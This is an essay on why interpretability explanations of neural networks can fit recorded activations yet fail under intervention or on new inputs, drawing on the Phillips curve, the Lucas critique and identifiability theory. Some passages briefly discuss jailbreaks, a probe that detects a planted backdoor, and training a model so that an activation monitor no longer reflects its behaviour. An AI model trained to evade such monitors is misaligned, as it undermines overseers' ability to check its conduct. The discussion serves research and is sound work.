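# Interpretability explanations that fit a model's activations but fail under intervention or on new inputs

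## What an explanation of a neural network claims

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the numbers that govern this arithmetic, often billions of them, until the network produces the right outputs on a large collection of examples. The finished network may do its job well without anyone knowing how. Mechanistic interpretability is the field of research that tries to explain what the parts of a trained network compute and how they together produce a behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name or refusing a dangerous request.

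An explanation of a neural network can match every recorded activation and still fail when someone changes part of the network or gives it an input unlike the recorded ones. Economists had the same problem in the 1970s, when a relationship that had fitted almost a century of data broke down after central banks changed their policies.

### Activations

A neural network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains how they build up by repeated addition in a transformer, the design behind today's language models. The model first turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, h. Each layer then adds to that list twice. First, an attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, giving h′ = h + Attn(h). Then a small network, the multi-layer perceptron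 (MLP), processes each position separately and adds its output, giving h′ + MLP(h′), which goes to the next layer. The model computes its prediction of the next word from the list produced by the last layer.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can observe a neural network exactly, repeat an experiment perfectly and intervene at any point in the computation, yet still struggle to understand the network. A researcher with a complete printout of the activations would still not know why the model refused a request. To explain the refusal, the researcher has to pick out some of the numbers and state what they represent and how they lead to the output.

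The claim that a pattern of activations "represents refusal" can mean different things. It might mean that the pattern predicts when the model will refuse, that changing the pattern changes how often the model refuses, or that the unmodified model arrives at its refusals through this pattern. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of one family of tools, separates claims about prediction and control from mechanistic claims because only mechanistic claims concern the computation of the unmodified model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly distinguish explanations that reproduce a model's outputs from those that also match its intermediate steps. For example, two programs can sort a list correctly by different methods, so a description of how one works would be false of the other even if it predicted the output perfectly.

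### Reading, changing, and trying other inputs

The easiest test uses only the activations. A researcher trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the input, such as whether a review is positive, from the activations h at one layer. A linear probe computes g(W·h + k), where W and k are learned during training and the function g converts the result into a prediction. If the probe does well on examples it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about that property.

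A layer's activations may contain a property that the model never uses. The layer can hold leftovers from earlier processing, or something that merely correlates with the property in the data, and a flexible enough probe can succeed on noise. Researchers guard against that last possibility with control tasks, in which they train a second probe on randomly labeled inputs and subtract its accuracy from the first probe's. But a good score still shows only what an outside classifier can extract. Yanai Elazar and colleagues compared how easily probes could read various properties with how much a language model's performance depended on them, and found no correlation.

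Learning what a model uses requires an intervention, which sets an activation to a chosen value and lets the rest of the network run. Ablation sets the activation to zero or an average to remove the component's contribution. Activation patching replaces it with the activation from the same place in the network during a run on a different input. Barez and colleagues write the effect as M(original run) − M(patched run), where M is a score of the output, such as how much higher the model scores the right answer than a wrong one. Steering adds a multiple α of a fixed vector v to the activations h, giving h + αv. A common choice for v is the average activation on prompts that the model refuses minus the average on prompts that it answers.

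These operations test somewhat different things. If ablating a set of components damages the behaviour, the components are necessary for it, at least in the conditions of the test. If the behaviour survives when the researcher replaces everything outside the set, the set is sufficient. Proposed circuits, which are subsets of a network's components thought to carry out a behaviour, are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour. A null result is also hard to interpret. If a researcher erases the direction that a probe relies on from the activations, the model may perform as well as before because a second copy of the information exists elsewhere.

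The remaining option is to change the network's input and leave the network itself alone. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) does this with features, the labelled, human-readable units into which an auxiliary network rewrites a model's activations. In one example, the most active features for a sentence concern culturing a pathogen. After a small change of wording they concern workplace culture, and a safety auditor who relied on them would let the request through. For the small language model GPT-2 and one such auxiliary network, the paper compares the twenty most active features before and after replacing one word with an adversarially chosen synonym. The overlap (features on both lists divided by features on either) averaged 0.37 across layers and 0.27 in the worst layer. The larger Gemma 2 2B was more stable, averaging 0.78. Not all of this instability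 comes from the explanation, because the underlying model changed its prediction of the next word for 21% of the one-word substitutions, and the features should change if the computation does.

### A network with two hidden units

A network small enough to check by hand shows how these tests differ. It takes two numbers, x1 and x2, has two hidden units, a = x1 and b = x2, and outputs a. In the training data, both inputs are 0 or both are 1, so x1 always equals x2.

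Someone who sees only the recorded activations could propose that the output copies a, that it copies b, or that it averages them. All three fit perfectly, as does w·a + (1 − w)·b for any w. A probe on b also predicts the output with 100% accuracy, although the network never uses b. These explanations are observationally equivalent, meaning that they produce the same observed data. Together they form an equivalence class, which more examples with x1 = x2 would not shrink.

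Setting b to 0 on the input x1 = x2 = 1 tests whether the output copies b or averages a and b. If it copied b, it would fall to 0, and if it averaged the two, it would fall to 0.5. It stays at 1, which rules out both explanations. The new input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 also rules them out, without any intervention, because it gives a and b different values.

Either test shows that w is 1. This is called identification, meaning that the evidence and the stated assumptions together leave only one answer. Here, one assumption is that the network computes a weighted average. Without that assumption, the formula a + b·(a − b) is also possible, since it fits the training data and gives 1 when a = 1 and b = 0. Testing a = 0 and b = 1 rules it out, because the formula gives −1 and the network gives 0.

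Anybody could read the answer off the weights of a network this small, but researchers depend on tests like these for a model with billions of weights. The example shows that matching the intermediate steps only on familiar data is not a strict enough standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the faithfulness of an explanation as close agreement between its intermediate values and the model's activations over a stated distribution of inputs. On the training data, "the output copies b" meets that definition because it always assigns the right values to a, b and the output, but it fails their separate requirement that explanations in this field be causal.

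### Reduced-form and structural explanations

Reduced-form and structural explanations take their names from economics. A reduced-form explanation fits activations or outputs under the conditions in which they were recorded, and is not claimed to hold if those conditions change. The parts of a structural explanation stay correct under a stated class of interventions and new inputs.

The essay *Gears vs Behavior* illustrates the difference with a sealed gearbox that has a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Given enough recordings, a statistical model can precisely predict the wheel's rotation from the crank's. But it cannot distinguish a box with three gears from a box with five that behaves identically, and there is no reason to trust it once a motor turns the crank faster than any human did, or someone throws a switch that disconnects the gears. A person who knows what the gears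 look like can predict the wheel's rotation in both cases. The motor introduces a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs an explanation was built on and those it is applied to, while the switch is an intervention.

More observational data does not turn an explanation that fits a model's activations into one that predicts the effects of interventions. *Reliability and Identifiability in Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on how markets react to news, contains a theorem that, under its assumptions, no method that uses only observational data can estimate the effect of the intervention studied there, regardless of the method's capacity or the amount of data. The paper's structural estimator succeeds because it uses knowledge of how market participants respond, which the data do not contain.

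Reduced-form explanations can still be useful. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that detects when a model with a deliberately planted backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off) is about to misbehave. The probe scores above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. As long as the conditions it was tested in persist, such an alarm only needs the information to be present in the activations.

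### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply these levels to neural networks in *Position* and ask which estimand each study needs, meaning the exact quantity that would answer its question. Evidence from one level does not support a claim at the next. Their running example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

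At the level of association, a researcher asks whether a layer's activations h help predict refusal y, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). A successful probe shows that they do, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may hold another concept that influences both the activations and the refusal.

An intervention experiment estimates p(y | do(h := h̃)), the probability of y when the experimenter overwrites h with the value h̃. If the refusal rate changes, then intervening on h affects refusal under the tested conditions. The result does not show that this is the only route to refusal, or that the effect will carry over to a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the model's refusals).

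A counterfactual question is about one particular run. For example, if a prompt got past the model's refusals, which change to the activations would have made the model refuse? Joshi and colleagues also ask what a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" would have produced if layer 5 had held the activations from a sentence about the Colosseum. In Pearl's procedure for such questions, one first infers the background factors that shaped the observed run, then makes the change, and then computes the outcome with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching carries out only the second step, and that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are really claims about interventions.

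This seems too strict as a point about raw activations. A network that draws no random numbers has no background factors other than its input and weights, which are both known, so rerunning the same sentence with layer 5 replaced does show what the model would have written with that change. The difficulty is real for questions about concepts. Asking what the model would have written if it had placed the tower in Rome requires a claim about which activations carry location and which should stay the same, and patching does not supply that claim.

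An answer about one run doesn't establish what happens in other runs. Pearl and Elias Bareinboim study whether a causal effect found in one setting holds in another, a problem they call transportability.

### A unit that stays at zero

Adding a third unit to the two-unit network shows why this further question matters. The new unit is c = max(0, x1 − 1), and the output becomes a + c. Whenever x1 is 0 or 1, c is 0.

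The explanation "the output copies a" matches the network's outputs on all four combinations of 0 and 1. Setting b to any value doesn't change the output, and setting a to 3 by hand makes the output 3, both consistent with the explanation. Ablating c has no effect because c is already zero on these inputs, and patching c from one of them into another replaces a zero with a zero. The explanation therefore passes every observational test on these inputs, and every intervention that leaves c at a value they produce. But on the input x1 = 3, a is 3, c is 2, and the network outputs 5 instead of 3.

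Forcing a to 3 is a different experiment from feeding in a 3, because c takes its value from x1 and changing a does not affect it. A researcher could have found the connection by setting c to 2 on a familiar input and watching the output rise by 2. But c never takes that value in the recorded data, and the result would not show whether any real input produces it. Such interventions can also activate dormant parallel circuits, in which case the experimenter would be measuring a pathway that the model was not using. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists among the unstated assumptions of activation patching that the patch does not do this.

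An explanation can also hold on new inputs but fail under intervention. Suppose x1 equals x2 in every future input and neither exceeds 1. The explanation "the output copies b" will then be correct for all of them, including values such as 0.4 that never occurred in training, but it will fail if someone sets b to 0. Evidence that an explanation holds on new inputs is therefore not automatically evidence that it holds under intervention, or vice versa.

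"The output copies a, as long as x1 is at most 1" is true of the enlarged network for any setting of a and b, so with that limit it is a structural explanation. Experiments that use only zeros and ones cannot show that a limit is needed or where it lies.

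## The Phillips curve and the idea of a structural equation

Economists can rarely set a variable to a chosen value and rerun the economy. They mostly have records of what happened under past policies, like someone who can read a network's activations but not change them. The Phillips curve, a relation between inflation and unemployment, is the best-known case in which people used such records to predict the effects of a new policy and were wrong.

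In 1958 A. W. Phillips fitted a curve to British data from 1861 to 1913, showing that wages rose faster when unemployment was low, and found that data from the following decades lay close to it. Two years later Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a similar curve for American prices and presented it as a "menu of choice" between unemployment and price stability. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) says that all three were more careful than later accounts suggest. Phillips called the policy conclusions tentative, and Samuelson and Solow warned that the policies of the next few years might shift the curve.

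In the late 1960s Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps explained why the Phillips curve would shift. Workers care about what their wages will buy, so if they expect 10% inflation they will ask for 10% more pay, and employers will have no reason to hire more of them. Inflation lowers unemployment only when it is higher than people expect, and only until their expectations catch up. Friedman concluded that there is always a temporary trade-off between inflation and unemployment but no permanent one.

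### Two market structures behind the same prices

A century of data could not easily settle whether Friedman was right, for a reason Tjalling Koopmans had set out in 1949. Koopmans belonged to the Cowles Commission, a research group that promoted the use of mathematics in economics. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, credits the group with the idea of a "policy invariant" parameter and with working out what it takes to recover one from data.

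Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, begins with the market for a single good. Each recorded price p and quantity q is the point where a demand curve and a supply curve cross, and both curves shift at random from one period to the next. Suppose that on average they are

demand: q = 10 − p

supply: q = 2 + p

so that they cross at p = 4 and q = 6. Koopmans imagines a prankster who adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation and passes the result off as demand. With these numbers, the fake demand curve is q = 22/3 − p/3. Two fifths of demand plus three fifths of supply gives a fake supply curve, q = 5.2 + 0.2p. The fake curves slope in the right directions, and they fit every recorded price and quantity as well as the true ones do, because the prankster has mixed the random shifts in the same proportions. No amount of data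 exposes the fraud. But the difference matters as soon as the government does something new. If it charges sellers a tax of 2 per unit, the true curves imply that the quantity falls from 6 to 5, and the fake ones that it falls only to 5.75.

Koopmans uses the term "structure" for a set of equations with specific numbers, together with a distribution for the random shifts. A model is the set of all structures the economist is prepared to consider. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they generate the same distribution of the endogenous variables (those the equations determine, here price and quantity) for all possible values of the exogenous variables (those set outside the equations). A parameter is identifiable if it has the same value in every structure in the model that is observationally equivalent to the true one. This definition assumes unlimited data, which separates identifiability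 from the problem of small samples.

What defeats the prankster is an assumption. Suppose the good is a crop, and rainfall r affects how much farmers supply but not how much people want to buy, so that supply becomes q = 2 + p + r. Solving the two equations for price and quantity gives

p = 4 − r/2

q = 6 + r/2

These solved equations are the reduced form in Koopmans's original sense, and enough data will always determine their coefficients. An extra unit of rain raises the quantity by a half and lowers the price by a half, so the demand curve must have a slope of −1. An equation that mixed demand with some supply would contain the rain term r, which the model excludes from the demand curve. The model has no similar restriction on the supply curve, so its slope stays unknown.

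This answer depends on the assumption. If rain also kept shoppers at home, the same calculation would give the wrong slope, and we could not detect the error from these records. Koopmans therefore describes all such inference as conditional on the model being valid. Hendry, Lu and Mizon add in *Model Identification and Non-unique Structure* (2001) that even a correctly identified model need not correspond to the underlying structure.

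The reduced form still correctly predicts the price after a wet season, and anyone who wants only that prediction needs neither slope. Haile (2021) explains in *Structural vs. Reduced Form* that, in general, a reduced form can be used to answer questions about changes that leave the mapping from exogenous variables to outcomes unchanged. A new tax alters that mapping. Haile also complains that economists now use "reduced form" for almost any equation they have not derived from a theory. The fitted Phillips curve is reduced-form in this looser sense.

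### Lucas's argument in numbers

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas showed how a Phillips curve could fit the data well without offering policymakers a lasting trade-off between inflation and output. In his model, producers see the price in their own market but not the general price level. When their price rises, they cannot tell whether demand has shifted towards their product, in which case they should produce more, or all prices have risen, in which case they should not. They assume some of each, so inflation raises output only when it is unexpected, and then only for a while.

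Let y be output relative to its trend, in percent, and suppose that

y = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose also that inflation has tended to be 0.8 times its value in the previous period, plus an unpredictable part, and that people have noticed this. They expect 0.8 times last period's inflation, so

y = 0.5 × inflation − 0.4 × last period's inflation.

An economist who knows nothing about expectations and regresses output on current and past inflation will find these two coefficients. Adding more lags will not improve the fit, because there is nothing left to explain.

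Now the government considers raising inflation from zero to 10% and keeping it there. The fitted equation predicts that output will rise by 5 in the first period and by 0.5 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 1 in every later period. The prediction for later periods is correct only while people keep expecting 8% and getting 10%. Once they expect 10%, the gain is 0.5 × (10 − 10) = 0. If inflation then varies unpredictably around 10%, the equation that fits the new data is y = 0.5 × inflation − 5, which no longer includes last period's inflation.

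Even the 0.5 might change with policy. In Lucas's model it is the product of β, which measures how readily producers shift output between periods, and θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²). Here τ² is the variance of relative prices across markets, and σ² is the variance of unexpected changes in the general price level. With β = 1 and equal variances, the product is 0.5. If a more erratic policy triples σ², θ falls to 1/4 and the response to a surprise halves, because producers learn that a price rise in their own market is usually inflation. Lucas expects β and τ² to be fairly stable, but an economist who estimates only the product cannot tell how much of it depends on policy.

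The general argument, which economists call the Lucas critique, is that people base their decisions partly on the policies they expect. When policy changes, their decisions change, and so do the coefficients of any equation that summarised the old decisions. Lucas accepted that the large economic models of the time gave good short-term forecasts, partly because forecasters kept re-estimating them and adjusting them after a run of errors. But he argued that this success had no bearing on whether the models could compare policies.

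The errors can be large. Another of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. An influential study had treated each change in the credit as permanent, but a firm that expects the credit to disappear will hurry to buy while it lasts. With a 14% cost of capital and 15% depreciation, a credit that firms know to be short-lived and frequently repeated raises the desired stock of equipment about seven times as much as the standard calculation implies. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio is about 4.5. Lucas thought a more realistic lag between decisions and purchases would reduce these ratios somewhat.

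Lucas thought economists could still evaluate policy by estimating how the behavioural coefficients themselves depend on the policy rule, which is feasible if the government follows a rule that people know and understand. In *Building a Structural Model*, Mouchart and Orsi (2016) define structural models in a way that makes their scope explicit. Each part of the model must agree with what the field already knows and be stable under a suitable class of interventions and changes in the environment. They add that no economic model can reasonably be considered universal.

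### Two equations with identical residuals

In *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics* (1975, published in a journal in 1976), Thomas Sargent proved that data from a single policy regime cannot show which of two rival equations is structural. One equation predicts output from past output and the money supply, and the other uses past output and surprises in the money supply, meaning the difference between its actual value and the best forecast of it. Sargent's *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality* explains the proof in plainer terms.

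As long as the central bank sets the money supply by one fixed rule, the best forecast is a fixed combination of past values of money and output. Substituting that forecast into the equation with surprises turns it into the equation without them, so the two equations have the same residuals (the parts of output they leave unexplained) in every period. Similarly, in the inflation example, 0.5 × inflation − 0.4 × last period's inflation equals 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation) in every period of the old regime.

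The two equations nevertheless imply opposite advice. If the coefficients on money itself stay the same when the rule changes, the central bank can steady the economy by adjusting the money supply whenever output drifts from the target. If the coefficients on surprises stay the same instead, output is the same under every predictable rule, because such a rule produces no surprises.

Only a change of regime can separate the two equations. Salih Neftci and Sargent found one in American data, where the rule for the money supply changed in 1965. They then tested whether each equation had kept its coefficients across the break. They rejected stability for the equation with money itself (p = 0.002) but not for the one with surprises (p = 0.062). Monthly data from 1919 to 1940, with a break after 1929, gave p-values of 0.008 and 0.076. Sargent called this evidence "fragmentary and unspectacular",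 which seems right. Since 0.062 only just misses the usual threshold of 0.05, the tests are evidence against the first equation but don't give much support to the second.

The same problem had already spoiled earlier tests of Friedman's theory. In 1970 Robert Gordon regressed inflation on its own past values and other variables, and found that the coefficients meant to capture expectations summed to 0.45. Gordon took this as evidence of a lasting trade-off, because Friedman's theory seemed to require a sum of 1. But the theory requires a sum of 1 only if people expect a rise in inflation to last. If they have learned that inflation tends to drift back towards its average, they will expect only part of a rise to persist, and the sum will be below 1 even if Friedman is right.

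### Five senses of "identified"

Economists have kept estimating the Phillips curve since, and many have claimed to identify its slope. Vansteenberghe argues that they meant five different things by this. The table applies the five meanings to an estimate of 0.2 for the effect of slack (unused capacity, such as unemployment) on inflation.

| Sense | What the estimate of 0.2 means | What it supports |
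|---|---|---|
| Fitted relation | A regression gives 0.2 in this sample | A description of the sample |
| Effect of an identified impulse | An outside disturbance, such as an unexpected change in interest rates, moved inflation and slack in this ratio | A measurement of an intervention that took place |
| Coefficient within a maintained model | If the model is true, the data allow no other value | Counterfactuals inside that model |
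| Policy-invariant primitive | The value would still be 0.2 under a different policy rule | An evaluation of a rule that nobody has tried |
| Set | The data and the defensible assumptions leave a range that includes 0.2 | A statement of what remains open |

Evaluating a new policy rule requires a primitive that does not change with policy. Vansteenberghe finds that successive generations of economists often claimed to have found one, or something close to it, and that later work showed they had found something weaker. Usually the estimate held up, but economists changed their view of what it measured.

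One reason is that a successful policy can hide the curve. Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro consider a central bank that offsets every change in demand before it can affect inflation. Inflation then moves only because of disturbances to costs, such as a rise in oil prices. When these push inflation up, the bank lets output fall, so high inflation appears alongside low output in the data. In their example, a regression gives a slope of −1/6 although the true slope is positive, because it reflects the bank's behaviour instead of how firms set prices.

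Jonathon Hazell and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by comparing regions of the United States. The regions share one central bank, whose actions affect them all and so drop out of the comparison. They found a small slope that had declined only modestly since the 1980s, and they attributed most of the fall in inflation in the early 1980s to changed expectations about long-run monetary policy. But the comparison measures a regional slope, and applying it to the whole country requires a model of how the regions interact.

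In other cases, researchers can justify only a range. Douglas Staiger, James Stock and Mark Watson estimated the unemployment rate at which inflation stays constant, a number central banks very much wanted. Their 95% interval ran from 4.3% to 7.3%.

### Whether the critique matters in practice

Economists can check whether an equation's coefficients stayed the same when policy changed in the past, but they cannot observe how the equation will behave under policies that do not exist yet. In 1983, Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard introduced the term super exogeneity for a property that includes the invariance of coefficients to policy changes. Past policy changes can refute a claim of super exogeneity, but the three economists wrote that super exogeneity for all possible changes "must remain a conjecture until refuted".

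The results of such checks conflict. Alogoskoufis and Smith, in *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, used annual data for Britain from 1857 to 1987 and for the United States from 1892 to 1987. The coefficients of their wage equations shifted substantially when the behaviour of inflation changed, first when countries abandoned the gold standard in 1914 and again when the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates broke up in the late 1960s. Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, studied the Federal Reserve's change of policy in October 1979 and found little direct effect on the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, although the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates did change.

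Glenn Rudebusch concluded in 2005 that the critique had only "a modest empirical importance" for models of monetary policy. Jesper Lindé had argued four years earlier that tests of super exogeneity cannot detect the problem in samples of the size economists have. If Lindé is right, finding no change is weak evidence that none occurred. Rudebusch considered this objection but thought weak tests were unlikely to explain why no shifts were found.

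Everyone may be partly right. The long series include the collapse of two monetary systems, which was obvious to everyone at the time, and most post-war policy changes were smaller. Blanchard's delay is also compatible with Lucas's argument, under which people can learn about a new policy gradually. But a central bank that mostly cares about the next two years might reasonably keep using an equation that takes three years to fail after a policy change.

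Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer tested Phillips curves and related equations across changes in American monetary policy. Some recent models with forward-looking expectations, which Lucas had found missing from earlier equations, appeared less stable than backward-looking equations that also fitted the data better. Deriving an equation from a theory of how people make decisions therefore does not make it structural, because the theory might be wrong.

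### Models and research designs

Some economists responded to this record by trying to build better models of behaviour. Others instead looked for situations, such as a randomised experiment or an accident of policy, where they could identify a causal effect by comparison without relying much on a model. Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke describe a "credibility revolution" in empirical economics and attribute it mostly to better research designs.

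The rainfall calculation is an early example of the tool they often use. Rain is an instrument, something that changes one variable and affects the outcome only through that variable. Guido Imbens and Angrist showed that when people respond differently to the same treatment, an instrument gives, under their assumptions, the average effect among those whose treatment it changed. Researchers can use a scholarship lottery, for instance, to estimate how college affected people who went because they won, but not how it affects those who would have gone anyway. Imbens has defended such estimates by arguing that a credible answer about some people is better than none, and that researchers can keep it separate from any extrapolation to the rest.

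Structural modellers reply that these studies also rest on assumptions, which are just harder to see. Keane, in *Structural vs. Atheoretic Approaches to Econometrics*, calls the contrast between approaches with many and few assumptions a false dichotomy. Haile gives the example of a researcher who uses two instruments to estimate the effect of price on the quantity sold. With the availability of substitutes as the instrument, a higher price appears to raise the quantity, while with the local manufacturing wage it appears to lower it. The researcher mistakenly concludes that the effect varies, when there is no such thing as "the" effect of price on quantity. Substitutes shift demand and so move the market along the supply curve, while wages shift costs and move it along the demand curve. Without at least a rough model of the market, the researcher cannot know which curve an estimate describes.

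Rust (2010), in comments on Keane's paper, adds that methods with weak assumptions gain credibility by narrowing the questions. They typically cannot predict the response to a policy that has not happened yet, the question that interested the Cowles Commission. Rust would judge a structural model by whether it predicts new data better than its competitors, since every model is false if taken literally.

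Structural models have not clearly done better by that standard. Heckman, although sympathetic to the approach, calls its empirical record mixed at best and notes that economic data have yielded few stable structural parameters. Rust (2014), in *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, concedes that truly policy-invariant parameters might not exist, and that economists often cannot use the data to choose between theories without adding convenient assumptions about the form of the equations.

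The most persuasive case that Rust describes used both approaches. Mexico's Progresa programme paid families to keep their children in school, and a randomised experiment measured its effects. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin estimated a model of how families decide about school and having children, using only the control group, which received no payments. They then used the model to predict the effects of the payments, and the prediction was reasonably accurate when compared with the treated group. Rust notes that Angrist and Pischke might credit the experiment. It was needed to test the forecast, but it could not by itself have produced one for a subsidy that no family in the data had received. For someone deciding how far to trust an explanation outside its original data, a successful prediction of this kind is better evidence than any argument about whose assumptions are milder.

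### Smaller questions and smaller interventions

Making a decision often doesn't require knowing the complete structure. Jacob Marschak, another member of the Cowles Commission, made this point in the early 1950s, and economists now call it Marschak's maxim. Heckman and Urzua state it in *Comparing IV with Structural Models* as a rule for choosing methods by their ability to answer well-posed economic problems with minimal assumptions. In practice, this means identifying only the combination of parameters that the decision depends on.

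Predicting the effect of a new tax on the crop market requires the slopes of both the supply and demand curves, unless the government has varied the tax before for reasons unrelated to the market. In that case, the past response of the quantity to the tax is enough to predict the effect of a tax of similar size. Koopmans gives another example, in which people's demand depends on their income this year and last year. Economists can tell from the data how important each income is relative to the other, but not how demand responds to price.

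Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, apply this reasoning to a central bank choosing a path for interest rates. Their equations predict each economic variable from the past values of all the variables, and many different sets of underlying causes would explain the prediction errors equally well. The bank does not have to choose among all of them. If it acts through unannounced changes, its best decision depends only on the effects of the policy shock. If it acts through announcements, it does not even need to distinguish between the different kinds of policy shock.

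A policymaker can also reduce the risk by making small changes. Eric Leeper and Tao Zha argued in 2003 that a fitted model remains a reasonable guide to "modest" interventions, those that do not lead people to revise their beliefs about how policy works. Suppose that the unpredictable part of inflation in the earlier example is typically about 1 percentage point. A single surprise of 1 point raises output by 0.5, as the fitted equation predicts, because it gives nobody a reason to think that the rules have changed. To raise inflation from zero to 10% and hold it there, the government has to produce a surprise of 10 points and then another of 2 points in every later period, all in the same direction, and people would notice and revise their beliefs.

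This gives a rough test of whether a proposal is modest, and serious proposals can fail it. Kitagawa and Martinalli calculated the best path of American interest rates over eight quarters from the start of 2006. Without announcements, the plan would have required large surprises several periods in a row, and they acknowledge that this makes continued surprise less credible. They also consider Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf's method for announced policies, which combines the measured effects of several kinds of policy news. The method avoids the Lucas critique in a large class of linear models if the economist can identify enough distinct kinds of news.

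### How far the comparison with networks goes

An explanation of a neural network can fail for the same reason the fitted Phillips curve did. Under the old policy, expected inflation always equalled 0.8 times last period's inflation, so nobody could tell from past data which of the two mattered for output. The training data likewise tied together units a and b of the two-unit network. In both cases, rival structures could not be distinguished until the relationship between the two variables changed.

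But a researcher studying a network can break the regularity at will by setting b to 0 and rerunning the same input, with everything outside the intervention unchanged. An economist cannot rerun 1975 with a different central bank. John Cochrane describes an extreme case, a standard model of monetary policy in which inflation is stable because of what the central bank would do in situations that never arise, so the data never contain that response. The dormant unit c in the earlier network is similar, except that a researcher can switch it on.

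The mechanism behind the Lucas critique is also missing in a trained network. The coefficients of the Phillips curve changed because people noticed the new policy and adapted to it, whereas a network's weights stay fixed when someone changes an activation. Other components may compensate when a researcher removes one, but they apply the same fixed functions to different numbers. The full list of weights is therefore a structural description of the network, correct for every input and every setting of the activations. Economists have never had a comparable description of an economy. Interpretability researchers have one from the start but cannot understand it, so they look for a shorter description that is still correct for the inputs and interventions they care about.

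Further training is an exception because it changes the weights. If a developer trains a model to avoid setting off a monitor that reads its activations, the relation between those activations and the model's behaviour may change because of the monitor. This is much closer to what Lucas described.

The advice to ask smaller questions carries over fairly well. Researchers with a pragmatic view of interpretability judge explanations by their uses, such as the backdoor alarm described earlier. The case for modest interventions also carries over, though for a different reason. A large steering vector can push activations to values that no real input produces, where the network's fixed functions may behave in unfamiliar ways, even though it does not change the network's beliefs about policy.

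Two of the economists' difficulties remain. Nobody has a sample of the inputs that a model will receive after its release, and the variables that an explanation mentions are as hidden as expected inflation was. A researcher can set any activation, but no activation is labeled "location" or "refusal". Koopmans could take price and quantity as given and ask which equations connected them, whereas the variables that a researcher measures in a network may themselves be mixtures of the underlying ones.

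## Recovering hidden variables from mixed signals

A microphone in a room where two people are talking records a mixture of their voices. With two microphones in different places, a computer can often recover both voices without any information about the speakers or the room. Someone looking for "location" or "refusal" in a layer's activations has a similar problem, because each activation may mix several concepts. Statisticians have worked out when the recordings alone are enough to recover the hidden sources.

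### Two sources and a rotation

Take two independent hidden sources, s1 and s2, each with a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) of mean 0 and variance 1. In the simplest case the recorded signals are the sources themselves, so x1 = s1 and x2 = s2. Someone who has only the recordings could propose different sources:

t1 = (x1 − x2)/√2

t2 = (x1 + x2)/√2

These are the original sources rotated by 45 degrees, and they also have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of x1 and x2, which is zero. Because they are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance implies that they are independent. The rotated sources therefore fit any amount of data exactly as well as the true ones, and so do sources rotated by any other angle.

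Interventions have different effects in the two versions. Raising s1 by one unit moves the data by (1, 0), while raising t1 by one unit moves them by (0.71, −0.71). If s1 is sentiment and s2 is topic, a researcher who mistakes t1 for sentiment and steers along it will also change the topic. The prankster in Koopmans's example mixes the supply and demand equations in the same way.

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains the problem by counting equations and unknowns. Once the means are known, covariances describe a Gaussian distribution completely. Two signals have two variances and one covariance, which give three equations, but a mixture of two sources has four unknown coefficients. For n signals there are about n²/2 equations and n² unknowns, so adding signals doesn't help.

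### Sources that are not Gaussian

Now let each source be a fair coin flip, +1 or −1. The rotated sources t1 and t2 then each take the values 0 and ±1.41. Their covariance is still zero, but they are no longer independent, because exactly one of them is 0 in every sample. Anyone who assumes that the true sources are independent can now reject the 45-degree rotation.

Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers hidden sources from mixed signals. It assumes that the sources are independent, that at most one of them is Gaussian, and that the mixture is linear and invertible, with as many signals as sources and no noise. Under these assumptions, the data determine the sources up to their order, scale and sign. Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich proved results that imply this in the 1950s. A sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so one can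 look for the sources by finding the combinations of signals that are furthest from Gaussian.

The remaining ambiguity is mostly harmless. A researcher would know which direction each source moves the data, but not which source to label "sentiment" or how large one unit of it is.

### Nonlinear mixtures

If the mixture can be nonlinear, independence is no longer enough to identify the sources. Darmois showed this in 1952 with a construction that works for any two variables, such as height and weight. It replaces each person's weight with their weight percentile among people of the same height. The percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so they are independent of height, and a person's height and percentile together determine their weight. Height and this percentile therefore qualify as the two independent sources.

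But we could just as well start with weight and take the percentile of height among people of the same weight. In the first version, raising the height source also raises weight, while in the second, raising the weight source also raises height. Any smooth combination of height and weight could also be the starting point. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this absurd, since independence alone would let us count any observed variable as a source.

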